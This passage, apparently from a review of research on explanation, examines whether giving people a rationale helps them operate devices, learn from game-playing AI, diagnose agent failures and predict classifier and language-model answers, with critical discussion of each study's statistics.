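Five people read only about the general principles of phasers, and nothing about the controls. Their text was as long as the others and gave many reasons. For instance, it explained that engineers had made the energy storage vessel doughnut-shaped because the energy had to leave within picoseconds and a compact vessel shortened its journey. This rationale for the vessel's shape doesn't help anyone decide which button to press. The last five people received no explanation.

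The table shows the average number of actions people tried in each situation.

| | Without story and reasons | With story and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Without connections to the controls | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| With connections to the controls | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Removing the story and the reasons made no difference to people who knew the connections. Knowing the principles without the connections may have helped a little, since 17.7 is lower than 24.3, but that difference was not statistically significant. With only five people in each of those groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

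Another reason for caution is that the normal procedures took five or seven actions in the earlier experiment, so an average of 6.3 is probably close to the minimum. Reasons could not have lowered that average much, though they might help with a harder device. The reasons also explained why the components existed, not why an operator should do one thing before another.

Kieras also wrote a program to show how connections could be enough. The program started with the diagram in symbolic form and about 50 general rules.

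1. Find a path along which power can flow from the source to the last component.
2. List the control settings that open that path.
3. Operate the controls in that order.
4. If this fails, use the lights to work out which component is broken.
5. Look for another path that avoids the broken component.

The program could operate the panel without information about why the components were there. It also accounted for a reasonable share of the variation in how long participants paused between actions, which suggests that their reasoning was similar to the program's. But both the program and the participants started with the goal of getting power to the last component.

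Kieras (1985), in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, drew from these results two conditions for when teaching people how a device works will help them use it. The information has to be specific enough for them to infer the exact steps, and inferring the steps has to be better than learning them by rote. He used these conditions to explain why nearly all earlier attempts to help people use text editors by teaching them how the editors work had failed. Some commands, such as pressing the up arrow to move up, need no explanation, and others are arbitrary choices by a programmer that users could not infer from computing theory. A rationale would not help with an arbitrary command either, for the same reason that it could not explain the order of MYCIN's rules.

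### The same facts, put differently

Kieras's groups differed in which facts they had. Other experiments gave everyone equivalent facts and found that the way they were put still mattered.

*Internalization and the use specificity of device knowledge* (1993) describes four experiments with a version of Kieras and Bovair's panel. People received different sets of instructions that conveyed equivalent information. They did one task faster with one set and another task faster with the other. This crossover remained after they had memorised the instructions and handed them back, and even after considerable experience with the device. Practice on the tasks themselves can eventually remove it.

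So one explanation may lead to better performance than another because its form suits the test, even if both contain the same facts. Suppose two people know the same things about the phaser panel, but one learned them as a diagram and the other as a list of what to do when each light stays off. The second person may diagnose a fault sooner because the list already gives the answer in the form they need. An experimenter who set only that task would wrongly conclude that lists give people a better understanding.

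Lombrozo and Gwynne found something similar with explanations by purpose and by mechanism. Their second narp experiment gave readers one explanation or the other. In the first, 252 people were given the same facts about the gene and the butterflies and explained in a sentence why narps had speckles. Either fact was a reasonable answer. People who answered with the function were more likely to generalise to plants that shared the function, as were people who read the functional explanation in the second experiment. The link between mechanistic answers and generalising to plants that shared the gene was weaker.

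People who choose a functional answer may already tend to think about functions, so the first experiment can't show that explaining in this way changes what they infer. The second experiment is more convincing because Lombrozo and Gwynne controlled the explanations. They also showed some participants sample explanations of one type about other things, and this nudged both their own explanations and their inferences. Samples about artefacts influenced reasoning about organisms roughly as much as samples about organisms did.

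Lombrozo had also found that explanations influence how people classify things. In a 2009 study, people learned about the holing, a flower with a chemical in its stem that makes it bend over, which lets field mice spread its pollen. People who explained the bending by the chemical later gave more weight to the chemical when deciding which of two mystery flowers was a holing, while people who explained it by pollination gave more weight to the bent stem.

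When people reason this way about a real machine, rather than an invented flower, their predictions can be right or wrong, as they are for the two delivery robots.

### What a "why" explanation contained

Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested explanations of a machine's decisions more directly in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (2009). Context-aware systems act on information that users do not type in, such as sensor readings. More than 200 people saw examples of a system's behavior with different types of explanation, then took a test of their understanding. Explanations of why the system did something led to better understanding and greater trust. Explanations of why it did not do something else led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately.

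A program generated these explanations automatically from the system's decision process. They answer "why" with the inputs and rules that led to the output, as a reasoning trace does, so they are not evidence for rationales, even though people who ask "why" often want a reason. A system that has only sensor readings and decision rules can show that a reading passed a threshold, but not why its designer chose that threshold. XPLAIN could give such reasons because it had kept a record of them.

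The experiment is evidence against the strong claim, because people understood a system better after reading explanations that left out its purpose. MYCIN's traces were of little use to students, but those students had to learn medicine. Lim and colleagues asked people about the system itself, which is what a trace describes.

### Learning a game by its rules or by its point

Terfloth and colleagues used the board game *Quarto!* to test the dual nature theory that Kroes helped to develop. Unlike the experiments above, theirs compared explanations of how something is built, explanations of what it is for, and explanations that link the two.

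*Quarto!* has 16 pieces, each tall or short, light or dark, square or round, and solid or hollow. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-four board. The first to complete a line of four pieces that share a feature wins. Unusually, each player chooses the piece that the opponent must place next.

The researchers recruited 104 students who had never played the game. Each listened to another student explain it, without knowing that the explainer worked for the researchers. The five explainers improvised, but they followed one of three instructions.

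- Structure-focused explanations dealt mainly with the pieces, the board and the rules.
- Purpose-focused explanations dealt mainly with goals, strategy and tactics.
- Integrated explanations gave both about equal time and pointed out how the design of the game creates its tactics.

A sentence that integrates the two might be "Because you choose your opponent's piece, a row of three tall pieces makes it dangerous to hand over a tall one." The listener learns a rule and what it means for someone who wants to win.

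The students then answered 25 agree-or-disagree questions about the rules and strategy, which measured what the researchers call comprehension. For six more questions, they saw a position in a game and had to pick the right answer from three to eight options. These questions measured "enabledness", the ability to use the knowledge, and were the study's closest measure to a transfer task.

| | Structure-focused | Purpose-focused | Integrated |
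|---|---|---|---|
| Students tested | 36 | 35 | 33 |
| Explainer's remarks about structure | 71.7% | 26.0% | 44.4% |
| Explainer's remarks about purpose | 5.9% | 57.1% | 38.7% |
| Average length of conversation | 266 seconds | 514 seconds | 455 seconds |

Terfloth and colleagues expected structure-focused explanations to be better for comprehension and purpose-focused ones to be better for the scenarios, but the two groups did about equally well on both parts of the test.

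The researchers then combined these two groups and compared them with the students who had heard integrated explanations. The integrated group did better on the scenarios (F(1,102) = 4.83, p = .030, partial eta squared = .045). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect, and researchers usually count anything below .05 as significant. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that is associated with the type of explanation, here 4.5%. The groups did not differ significantly in comprehension (p = .349).

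### How much weight the game can bear

The advantage of integrated explanations is fragile. A test that kept all three groups separate found no significant difference on the scenarios (p = .087). In pairwise comparisons, the integrated group did significantly better than the purpose-focused group before correction for multiple comparisons (p = .020) but not after (p = .064). Its advantage over the structure-focused group was not significant even without correction (p = .156). The study doesn't show that integrated explanations are better than each kind of focused explanation, although Terfloth and colleagues sometimes describe the result that way.

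The effect also depends on excluding two participants who failed an attention check. With them included, the comparison with the combined groups is no longer significant (p = .111). Excluding inattentive participants is common, and the researchers report both results, but a solid effect should remain significant with two more people in the sample.

The scenario test was also imprecise. Its reliability was .49 on a scale where 1 would mean that the six questions measured the same ability without error, so roughly half of the variation in scores was noise. Noise does hide real differences on average, which is why Terfloth and colleagues argue that their estimate is conservative. But when a noisy test gives a significant result in a small sample, the result often exaggerates the real effect.

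The conversations also differed in length. Integrated explanations lasted 70% longer than structure-focused ones, so the extra time could explain their advantage over those. Extra time does not as easily explain their advantage over purpose-focused explanations, which lasted even longer.

The researchers found no significant relationship between how often an explainer switched between structure and purpose and any of the students' scores. If linking the two is what helps, more switching might be expected to raise scores. However, an explainer can switch between topics without connecting them, and the researchers did not count the connections.

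The lack of a difference between the two focused groups should be interpreted just as carefully. Many students scored near the maximum on some of the questions, which left little room for differences to appear. The comprehension score also combines questions about structure with questions about purpose, so the groups' totals could have been the same even if one group had done better on the rules and the other on strategy. The researchers combined the questions because their statistical analysis could not separate the two kinds.

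Every group heard about both structure and purpose. Explanations focused on purpose still had to include the rules, which took up about a quarter of what the explainers said. Explainers who were supposed to stick to structure talked more about purpose as the conversation went on, and the share of their classifiable remarks that concerned structure fell from 96% in the first third to 82% in the last third. The study also had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show how much any of the explanations improved understanding.

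### Learners who supply the reasons themselves

The clearest counterexample to the strong claim is the group that learned the panel's connections but not the story or the reasons. They needed about a quarter as many actions as people who received no explanation, and they handled faults that nobody had described to them.

Those who think an explanation must give the rationale can reply that these people already knew the goal. They can also point to what the students in the earlier experiment said as they worked. A student who says they are turning on a switch because it sends power to the phasers is giving a rationale for that step, since the remark connects the action to a goal through a fact about the device. On this view, the students needed the rationale to succeed.

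But the students had worked out the reason for that step from the goal and the diagram, without being told it. This is a problem for the premise that people cannot reliably work out a missing rationale for themselves. They evidently can when they know the goal and the device is as simple as this one, with a few parts that each either pass power along or do not. But a student could not discover from the tetracycline rule alone that the drug stains teeth. An explanation therefore needs to include the rationale when the learner does not know, and cannot work out, the facts that connect the behaviour to its goal.

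People usually know what an everyday device is for but not how it works, so they gain little from being told its purpose. In another study from the same project, Kieras asked students to describe familiar equipment, such as television sets, from memory. They largely agreed on what each device was for and how to operate it, but their accounts of how it worked inside were sketchy and inconsistent.

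It is less clear how far someone could get with the purpose alone, because acting on a goal requires some knowledge of what one's actions will do. The people who read about the principles of phasers came closest to having only the purpose, and they needed almost three times as many actions as those who knew the connections. The purpose-focused students did well at *Quarto!*, but they had also heard the rules.

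An experimenter could test more strictly whether people need to know the goal by giving them the panel's diagram, without telling them which light matters, and asking them to predict which lights will come on for each setting of the controls. On a panel that only passes power along, the diagram determines the answer, so knowing the goal could not improve a correct prediction.

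## Evidence from learning with artificial agents

Chess programs play far better than most people, so a player can learn from them by copying their moves or by finding out the reasons for those moves. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested whether giving players the reasons helps more than giving them the moves alone. Everyone in the experiment knew that the goal was checkmate, but weak players often can't see how a particular move serves that goal. The experiment therefore tests rationales more directly than the control panel experiment did.

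### Reasons for a chess move

Das and Chernova used Stockfish, a chess engine whose utility function scores positions by combining more than 100 weighted factors. Their Rationale-Generating Algorithm (RGA) turns the score into sentences.

1. Stockfish recommends a move and supplies the factors behind its score.
2. RGA puts the factors on a common scale so that it can compare them.
3. It ranks them by weight and keeps the few that matter most. One might be "PassedPawns = 0.7", which concerns pawns that can safely advance to the far side of the board and become queens.
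4. It writes a sentence for each of these factors, giving a reason for the move. If the player proposes one of the worst third of the available moves, it writes a warning against that move.

Stockfish's factors did not include checkmate, which a learner would want to know about. A second version, RGA+, therefore adds three facts that a human expert would mention: whether a move captures a piece, gives check, or leads to checkmate within the next couple of moves. It gives these more weight than Stockfish's own factors.

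Sixty people who knew the rules of chess but were not experts played simplified endgames on three consecutive days. One group practised without help. A second saw the best move highlighted, as in most chess apps. The other two groups saw the same highlight with reasons from RGA or RGA+. Each day, everyone played three games without help, three with whatever help their group received, and three more without help. Only the unaided games counted, so the experiment measured what people had learned.

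Das and Chernova measured the share of games won, counting draws and unfinished games as half a win, and how each move ranked among all legal moves.

| Comparison | Games won | Quality of moves |
|---|---|---|
| RGA and no help | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| RGA and highlights alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| RGA+ and no help | RGA+ better | RGA+ better |
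| RGA+ and highlights alone | RGA+ better | No significant difference |
| RGA+ and RGA | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Highlights alone did not clearly improve on unaided practice either. Das and Chernova conclude that people need reasons as well as good moves, but players who received RGA's reasons did no better than those who saw only highlights, so simply giving reasons was not enough.

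The RGA+ reasons may have worked because they mentioned checkmate. A beginner who reads that a move increases "mobility" (the number of legal moves available) still has to know why mobility helps to win, whereas "this leads to checkmate" needs no further explanation. This would fit Clancey's idea that an explanation has to reach something the learner already understands. However, the difference between the two kinds of reasons was not significant, and each group had only about 15 people. The messages may also have helped just by reminding players to look for checkmate, which a general tip could have done.

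Players with RGA+ were more likely than those with highlights alone to say they had improved, even after the first day, when the groups' results did not yet differ.

### When explanations make players worse

A correct explanation can still do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) used a program that learned to win at noughts and crosses and expressed its strategy as logical rules. They turned the rules into text and pictures, then compared people who studied these explanations with people who practised without them. They call an explanation harmful if the people who studied it end up less accurate than those who did not.

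Ai and colleagues found no consistent effect in their first three trials, with London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers. They suspect that the adults knew the game too well to improve much and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but the resemblance is hard to spot.

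Participants chose the best move in 15 positions, worked through nine examples with the correct answers, and then were tested on rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. One group also received explanations of the nine examples. The explanations used the idea of a pair, which means holding two of the three territories needed to win while the third is still free. The main results come from 58 online participants whose starting scores were close to average.

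| Moves needed to win | The program's rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One | Make a move that wins. | No significant effect |
| Two | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none. | Better (p = .028) |
| Three | Make exactly one pair. After the opponent's reply you will have none, but you can then use the two-move rule. | Worse (p = .005) |

The two-move rule works because an opponent can block only one pair at a time. The three-move rule is also a correct way to win, but people did worse after studying it. So an explanation can fail even when it connects an action to its goal.

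Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window, which has two limits. One is the number of possible rules a learner has to search through. They calculate this from the number of clauses in a rule (n), the number of patterns for building a clause (m), the number of basic concepts (p) and the most conditions a clause can have (j):

possible rules = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

For the Island Game, m is 4 and both p and j are 2. That gives 1,024 possible rules with two clauses, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven, the number of clauses in the three-move rule. From participants' descriptions of their strategies, the researchers estimated that the online participants could manage about two clauses and a small group of university students about four. They think people learned only part of the three-move rule and played worse as a result.

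Using the explanation must also take less effort than solving the problem directly. Counting pairs saves a player from looking several moves ahead, but "make a move that wins" saves no work.

This account fits all three results, but Ai and colleagues estimated the clause limit from the same experiment they used to test it. An independent test would require setting the limit in advance and trying it on another game.

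Few people could state the rule that seems to have helped them. In another group of online participants, 2 of 37 descriptions of two-move strategies were good after the explanations, compared with 1 of 33 without them. The researchers mostly asked about moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over, so these figures probably understate what people knew. Still, they suggest that a test of recall could miss some of the benefit of an explanation.

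### Learning a strategy without the reasons

People can also learn a useful strategy from a machine that never gives reasons. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes a tutor that corrects how people plan. In its main exercise, a player moves a spider three steps from the centre of a web to the edge, gaining or losing money at each step. The amounts are hidden, and revealing one costs $1. The amounts are at most $4 at the first step, $8 at the second and $48 at the third.

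The best strategy is to look at the final amounts first, and to stop looking as soon as one of them turns out to be a gain of $48. The reason is that the last step matters far more than the others. The tutor does not mention this reason. Instead, it calculates the value of every click a player could make, which is how much the player can expect to earn, after fees, by making that click and then planning perfectly. It then compares the player's click with the best one:

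loss = value of the best click − value of the click made

After a poor click, the tutor makes the player wait and highlights where they should have clicked.

Callaway and colleagues compared the tutor with practice alone and with ordinary feedback on moves, such as "You should have gone left." They tested everyone without feedback. A score of 0 means doing no better than picking a route at random, and 100 means matching the best strategy the researchers could calculate. Each row of the table is a separate experiment.

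| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Harder task with five steps | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step task a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The first three rows are strong evidence that people can learn a strategy without its rationale, apply it to a harder problem and remember it the next day. Feedback on moves did not help in these tests, and highlighted moves had not clearly helped in chess. In both cases, learners learned what they should have done but not what to look at when deciding. The tutor showed learners what to look at, and RGA+ may have done the same by drawing attention to checkmate.

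The road trip was a harder test of transfer because it looked different from the web. People had to find cheap hotels on a route ending in a city with an airport. Hotel prices varied most in airport cities, so it again made sense to start at the end. After training, the researchers had also asked everyone who practised on the web where else the lessons might apply. People trained by the tutor still checked an airport hotel first on only 46.3% of trips, compared with 39.4% in each of the other two groups. Their advantage over people given feedback on their moves was not significant.

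In a follow-up experiment, people kept using the tutor's strategy in a new environment where it was neither especially good nor especially bad. Callaway and colleagues take this as evidence that people had learned a specific strategy rather than something about how the environment worked. Clancey's argument about the tetracycline rule predicts this kind of mistake, since someone who doesn't know why a rule works can't tell where it stops working. But these experiments can't show whether giving people the reason would have helped, because nobody was given it. Callaway and colleagues suggest adding explanations of why a different click would have been better.

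### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach four chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level. The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, were the most expert learners in any of these studies.

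The researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity along its preferred line of play with its activity along worse lines, looking for patterns that distinguished the two. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. For each remaining pattern, they made puzzles from positions in which it shaped AlphaZero's plan.

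The grandmasters first tried some puzzles unaided. They then saw how AlphaZero would continue in the same positions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The researchers never named or described the ideas. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

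The study had no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Seeing several strange moves may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, although Schut and colleagues think players at this level are less prone to that. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept.

The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's continuations as well as its moves, so they could see what each move led to. In one puzzle, the grandmaster had wanted to play a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first, Black attacks it with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, and White's queen sacrifice a few moves later works only because of this. An expert who plays through the line can find this reason for the seemingly wasteful detour, but a beginner might miss it.

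One grandmaster's notes on another puzzle include such reasons, for example that a queen move stops an enemy knight from reaching a good square. So the study shows that experts can learn without being told a rationale, but they may have worked one out themselves. This fits the prediction that people who can work out a rationale gain little from hearing it, but testing that prediction would have required giving some of the grandmasters the reasons in words.

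### Better results without learning

The chess and planning experiments above tested people after the help had stopped. This matters because a player can do better with help without learning anything from it, as *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates.

Stockfish recommends the move that is best if perfect play follows. A weak player may not be able to follow it up, and might do better with a simpler move. Narayanan and colleagues therefore trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating will continue and what result they can expect. Their method chooses the move with the largest gain:

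gain = expected result after the recommended move − expected result after the player's own choice

Both terms assume that the player will go on making their usual mistakes.

The researchers simulated games from randomly chosen positions. For weak players (rated 800), one move from this method raised the win rate by over 2 percentage points more than one move from Stockfish did. For strong players (rated 2400), the difference was about 0.3 points.

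They then recruited 20 people to play 600 games. Each game began just after a move chosen by the new method, by Stockfish or by a human player. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the new method's moves than after Stockfish's or a human's, and for the weakest group the method's lead over Stockfish was more than 35 percentage points. The method had no advantage over Stockfish for players rated above 2000. These differences are much larger than people would see in ordinary play, because the researchers picked positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points.

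The players did better without any explanation of the moves, because they had positions they could handle. The study did not test their skill afterwards. Narayanan and colleagues warn that such help may even slow learning by keeping players out of the difficult positions they most need to practise. For example, a good assistant steers a weak player away from a complicated attack that a good teacher might choose for the next lesson.

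The same distinction affects how to test explanations. If Das and Chernova had counted the games played with help, a player could have scored well by following the highlighted moves without reading the reasons.

### Finding out why an agent failed

People who live or work with an artificial agent often want to know why it did something wrong and how to stop it happening again, rather than to acquire its skills. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to show people the situation the agent had expected.

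Some agents learn a world model, which predicts what will happen if they take a given action. Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model, trained on the same experience played backwards. Their method applies when a user wishes the agent had done something else.

1. The forward model predicts what the user's preferred action would have led to.
2. The reverse model takes that outcome and that action and generates an image of the situation that would have come before them.
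3. The user compares the image with the real situation to see what would have had to be different for the agent to take that action.

Seventy people watched videos of an agent trying to make coffee in a simple computer game. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that people could not get the answers from common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the agent's surroundings after training it. Everyone saw the video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw what the agent had expected at each snapshot. Everyone then identified the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four events, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

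| What the researchers had done | Correct with expected images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

People with the extra images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took no more time. Unlike the ratings, the diagnoses measure performance, and they improved a great deal. The images explain causes without giving a rationale, and both groups already knew the agent was supposed to make coffee, so the result is evidence against the strong claim about rationales.

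This evidence is limited, though, because the images nearly showed participants the answer. If the expected image contains a cow and the real snapshot does not, a participant can report a missing cow without understanding much about the agent. The researchers did not ask anyone to predict how the agent would cope with a new change. Singh and colleagues suggest that people could use such images to control what an agent does by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this. They also deliberately trained their agents to be brittle, and such agents may be easier to diagnose than ones that adapt.

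### What people like to hear

Other studies of how to explain an agent's behaviour measured only people's opinions. Gyevnar and colleagues showed 54 people short animations of a car in traffic and asked them to explain its behaviour in several ways. Another 382 people then rated the quality of the explanations and how well they helped someone judge when to trust the car.

The raters preferred explanations written in answer to questions about the car's purposes or about what had influenced it, and liked counterfactual explanations less. They rated the first two kinds about equally. In one scene, where the car slows for a right turn and then stops at a crossing, an explanation that the car wanted to obey the law and keep pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, and one that cited the waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn scored 4.78. Across all the explanations, though, the best predictor of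 a high rating was how much the raters thought an explanation mentioned the car's goals.

When Gyevnar and colleagues asked people only to describe what the car did, 38% of the descriptions mentioned a purpose. People readily take the intentional stance towards a car, so they may already have assumed the purpose that an explanation gives. The study did not test whether any of the explanations helped people predict what the car would do next.

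People's preferences also vary with the system. Gyevnar and colleagues cite research on simpler systems, in which people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with mechanistic ones and predicted the system better after reading the counterfactuals. One of these systems judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. If it classifies someone who drank five units as over the limit, a reader who is told that three units would have been under it can infer that the threshold is between three and five. A reader told only that five units put this person over the limit would be much less certain of the threshold.

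People may even prefer reasons that an agent could not have had. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) recorded people thinking aloud as they played *Frogger*, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river, and trained a network to produce similar remarks about an artificial player's moves. The artificial player needed to see only a small area around the frog. One version of the network used that area, while another used the whole board and produced longer, more detailed reasons. People generally preferred the detailed reasons, although these could mention cars and logs that had played no part in the decision.

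Ehsan and colleagues openly define a rationale as what a person might say in the same situation, whether or not it reveals how the agent decided. Das and Chernova took the term from that work, but most of RGA's reasons came from factors that Stockfish had used.

### Explanations that lower confidence

Accurate reasons are much easier to give for some agents, such as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. These programs explicitly represent goals, possible plans and the conditions for choosing each plan, so an explanation can list the goals, beliefs and preferences that actually led to an action. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) gives the example of a robot that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague was out of her office and that the robot prefers kitchen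 coffee to shop coffee. The answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of someone else's?" needs only two parts, that the robot's own card was available and that it prefers to use that one.

Winikoff had people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Some were given full explanations, some the shorter contrastive ones and some none. He analysed responses from 104 people, covering their trust, preference, belief that the system had acted correctly and self-rated understanding.

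People trusted both systems more after contrastive explanations than after full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Contrastive explanations raised self-rated understanding in only one of the six scenarios. When people could compare the two types, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others.

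In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complicated. But lower confidence does not necessarily mean worse understanding. Someone who learns a robot's reasons may disagree with one, while someone who knows only what it did may assume that it had a good reason. Winikoff would have had to ask people what the robot would do next to find out whether the explanations had worsened their understanding.

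## Evidence on predicting a model's answers to new inputs

Researchers have often tested whether explanations help someone predict how a classifier or language model will answer new inputs. Some compare a model's stated reasons with feature attributions, which give no reasons. In many newer experiments, another language model makes the predictions instead of a person.

### People working from feature attributions

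Hase and Bansal collected more than 2,100 predictions from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five types of explanation.

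- LIME listed the five features that mattered most, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a few words whose presence made the same prediction very likely.
- A decision-boundary explanation changed the input in small steps until the prediction flipped.
- A prototype explanation showed the known case that the network treated as most similar.
- A composite explanation combined the other four.

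None of these explanations shows why a prediction makes sense given a goal, so the strong claim about rationales implies that none should help, but two did. LIME raised people's accuracy on the income data by about 11 points, from an average of 71% (p = .014). Prototypes raised accuracy on altered inputs by nearly 10 points, from 63% (p = .032). But Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped, so the two gains are only modest evidence against the strong claim.

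LIME raised accuracy by only 1 point on the film reviews. One possible reason is that the words that matter in one review may never appear in another, whereas a table has the same columns for every person, so a student who sees a weight for education in one case can use it in the next. Students rated the composite explanations among the best, but these did not clearly improve their predictions of either network's answers.

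Feature weights also helped people in a much larger experiment. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, tested whether 400 online participants could carry an explanation from one prediction task to a related one. Some participants worked on the risks of diabetes and heart disease, and others on levels of fine and coarse particles in the air. A neural network made the predictions. A simpler program, the AI Explainer, approximated the network by giving each factor a weight:

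estimate = average prediction + sum of (weight × the factor's distance from its average)

The new kind of explanation adapts these weights to the second task by multiplying each one by a scale:

new weight = scale × old weight

For example, age counts 1.6 times as much toward the heart disease score as toward the diabetes score, and body mass index counts about the same. Average blood sugar counts about a fifth as much, and in the opposite direction. If each extra year of age adds 0.5 points to the diabetes score, it adds 0.8 points to the heart disease score.

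All participants learned the weights for the first task. For the second task, one group received no explanation, one saw only the first task's weights, one saw only the second task's weights, and one saw the first task's weights with the scales. Participants estimated the Explainer's output for 20 cases from both tasks. They made each estimate from memory, then revised it if they had an explanation to look at.

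People who received an explanation for the second task estimated its outputs more accurately than people who did not. The group with the scales did best overall and was also best at remembering the second task's weights and judging how the weights differed between the tasks. The type of explanation had an overall effect on accuracy for air pollution (p = .0016). For disease, the effect depended on whether a case came from the first task or the second (p = .0005). In earlier interviews with 16 students, those without an explanation for the second task tended to reuse the first task's weights, which caused errors.

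So people can apply what they learn from feature weights to a new task without hearing a rationale. No participant learned why age matters more for heart disease, so Wang and colleagues cannot show whether knowing the reason would have made the scales easier to remember. Their main measure was how well participants predicted the Explainer, which only approximates the network. Someone could score well by learning the weights and still be wrong about the network wherever the Explainer differs from it.

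### People working from a model's own reasons

Readers may use a language model's written explanation of one answer to predict its other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested whether such predictions are correct. In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find too, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find.

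On a set of yes-or-no questions, the answers readers inferred matched the model's about 80% of the time. No one in the experiment was asked to predict without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. People's opinions of whether an explanation was factually correct and coherent did not predict whether it led them to the right inference.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from January 2026, adds the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Its 28 volunteers saw a question, the answer from a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question, then guessed the robot's answer to the follow-up. They guessed again after seeing the robot's explanation of its first answer. The researchers used 50 starting questions, each with seven follow-ups made in different ways.

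| How the follow-up differed from the first question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added facts ("Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?") | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term ("a car" with "a sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption (France has a president, not a king) | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a quantity ("all birds" to "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
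| GPT-4 wrote a new question | 46% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3 wrote a new question | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 wrote a new question | 56% | 54% |
| All follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With the explanations, the volunteers made about 15 more correct guesses out of 700 overall, a normalised gain of about 5% (the share of errors removed). This improvement could easily be chance. Because the volunteers guessed twice, they may also have improved just by thinking again.

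People's confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale after they read the explanations. Their accuracy rose much less, and more than a third of their predictions were still wrong.

### When a stated criterion helped

The volunteers also wrote down how they had reached each guess, and these notes suggest why the explanations helped with some questions and not others. People did better when an explanation gave a criterion that applied to the follow-up question. For example, one of GPT-4's explanations mentioned that the National School Lunch Program offers free or low-cost lunches to eligible students. A volunteer inferred from the word "eligible" that GPT-4 would not answer that most American students were guaranteed a lunch.

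Other explanations agreed with what people had already guessed. When a follow-up only rephrased the first question, most volunteers correctly expected the same answer, so an explanation could add little.

Some follow-up questions changed a condition that the explanation did not cover. For example, GPT-4's explanation was that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up question changed the conditions, and the volunteer could not tell whether GPT-4 would give the same answer.

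Explanations could also turn a correct guess into a wrong one. After GPT-4 compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, a volunteer wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. The comparison sounded relevant but did not determine GPT-4's answer.

These cases fit what people learned from the control panel. Volunteers already knew that the robot was trying to answer correctly, just as the operators knew which light had to flash. The volunteers lacked the information that connected this goal to a particular answer, which a criterion such as eligibility supplied. But the notes are only illustrations, because the researchers picked them to represent patterns in the results. Testing the idea would require removing the criterion from some explanations and the surrounding justification from others.

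### The same test with model predictors

The January researchers also gave the test to two language models, a weaker and a stronger one, which they call judges. Both gained far more than the volunteers did.

| Predictor | Gain from chains of thought | Gain from post-hoc explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| Stronger model | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |
| 28 people, both types together | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

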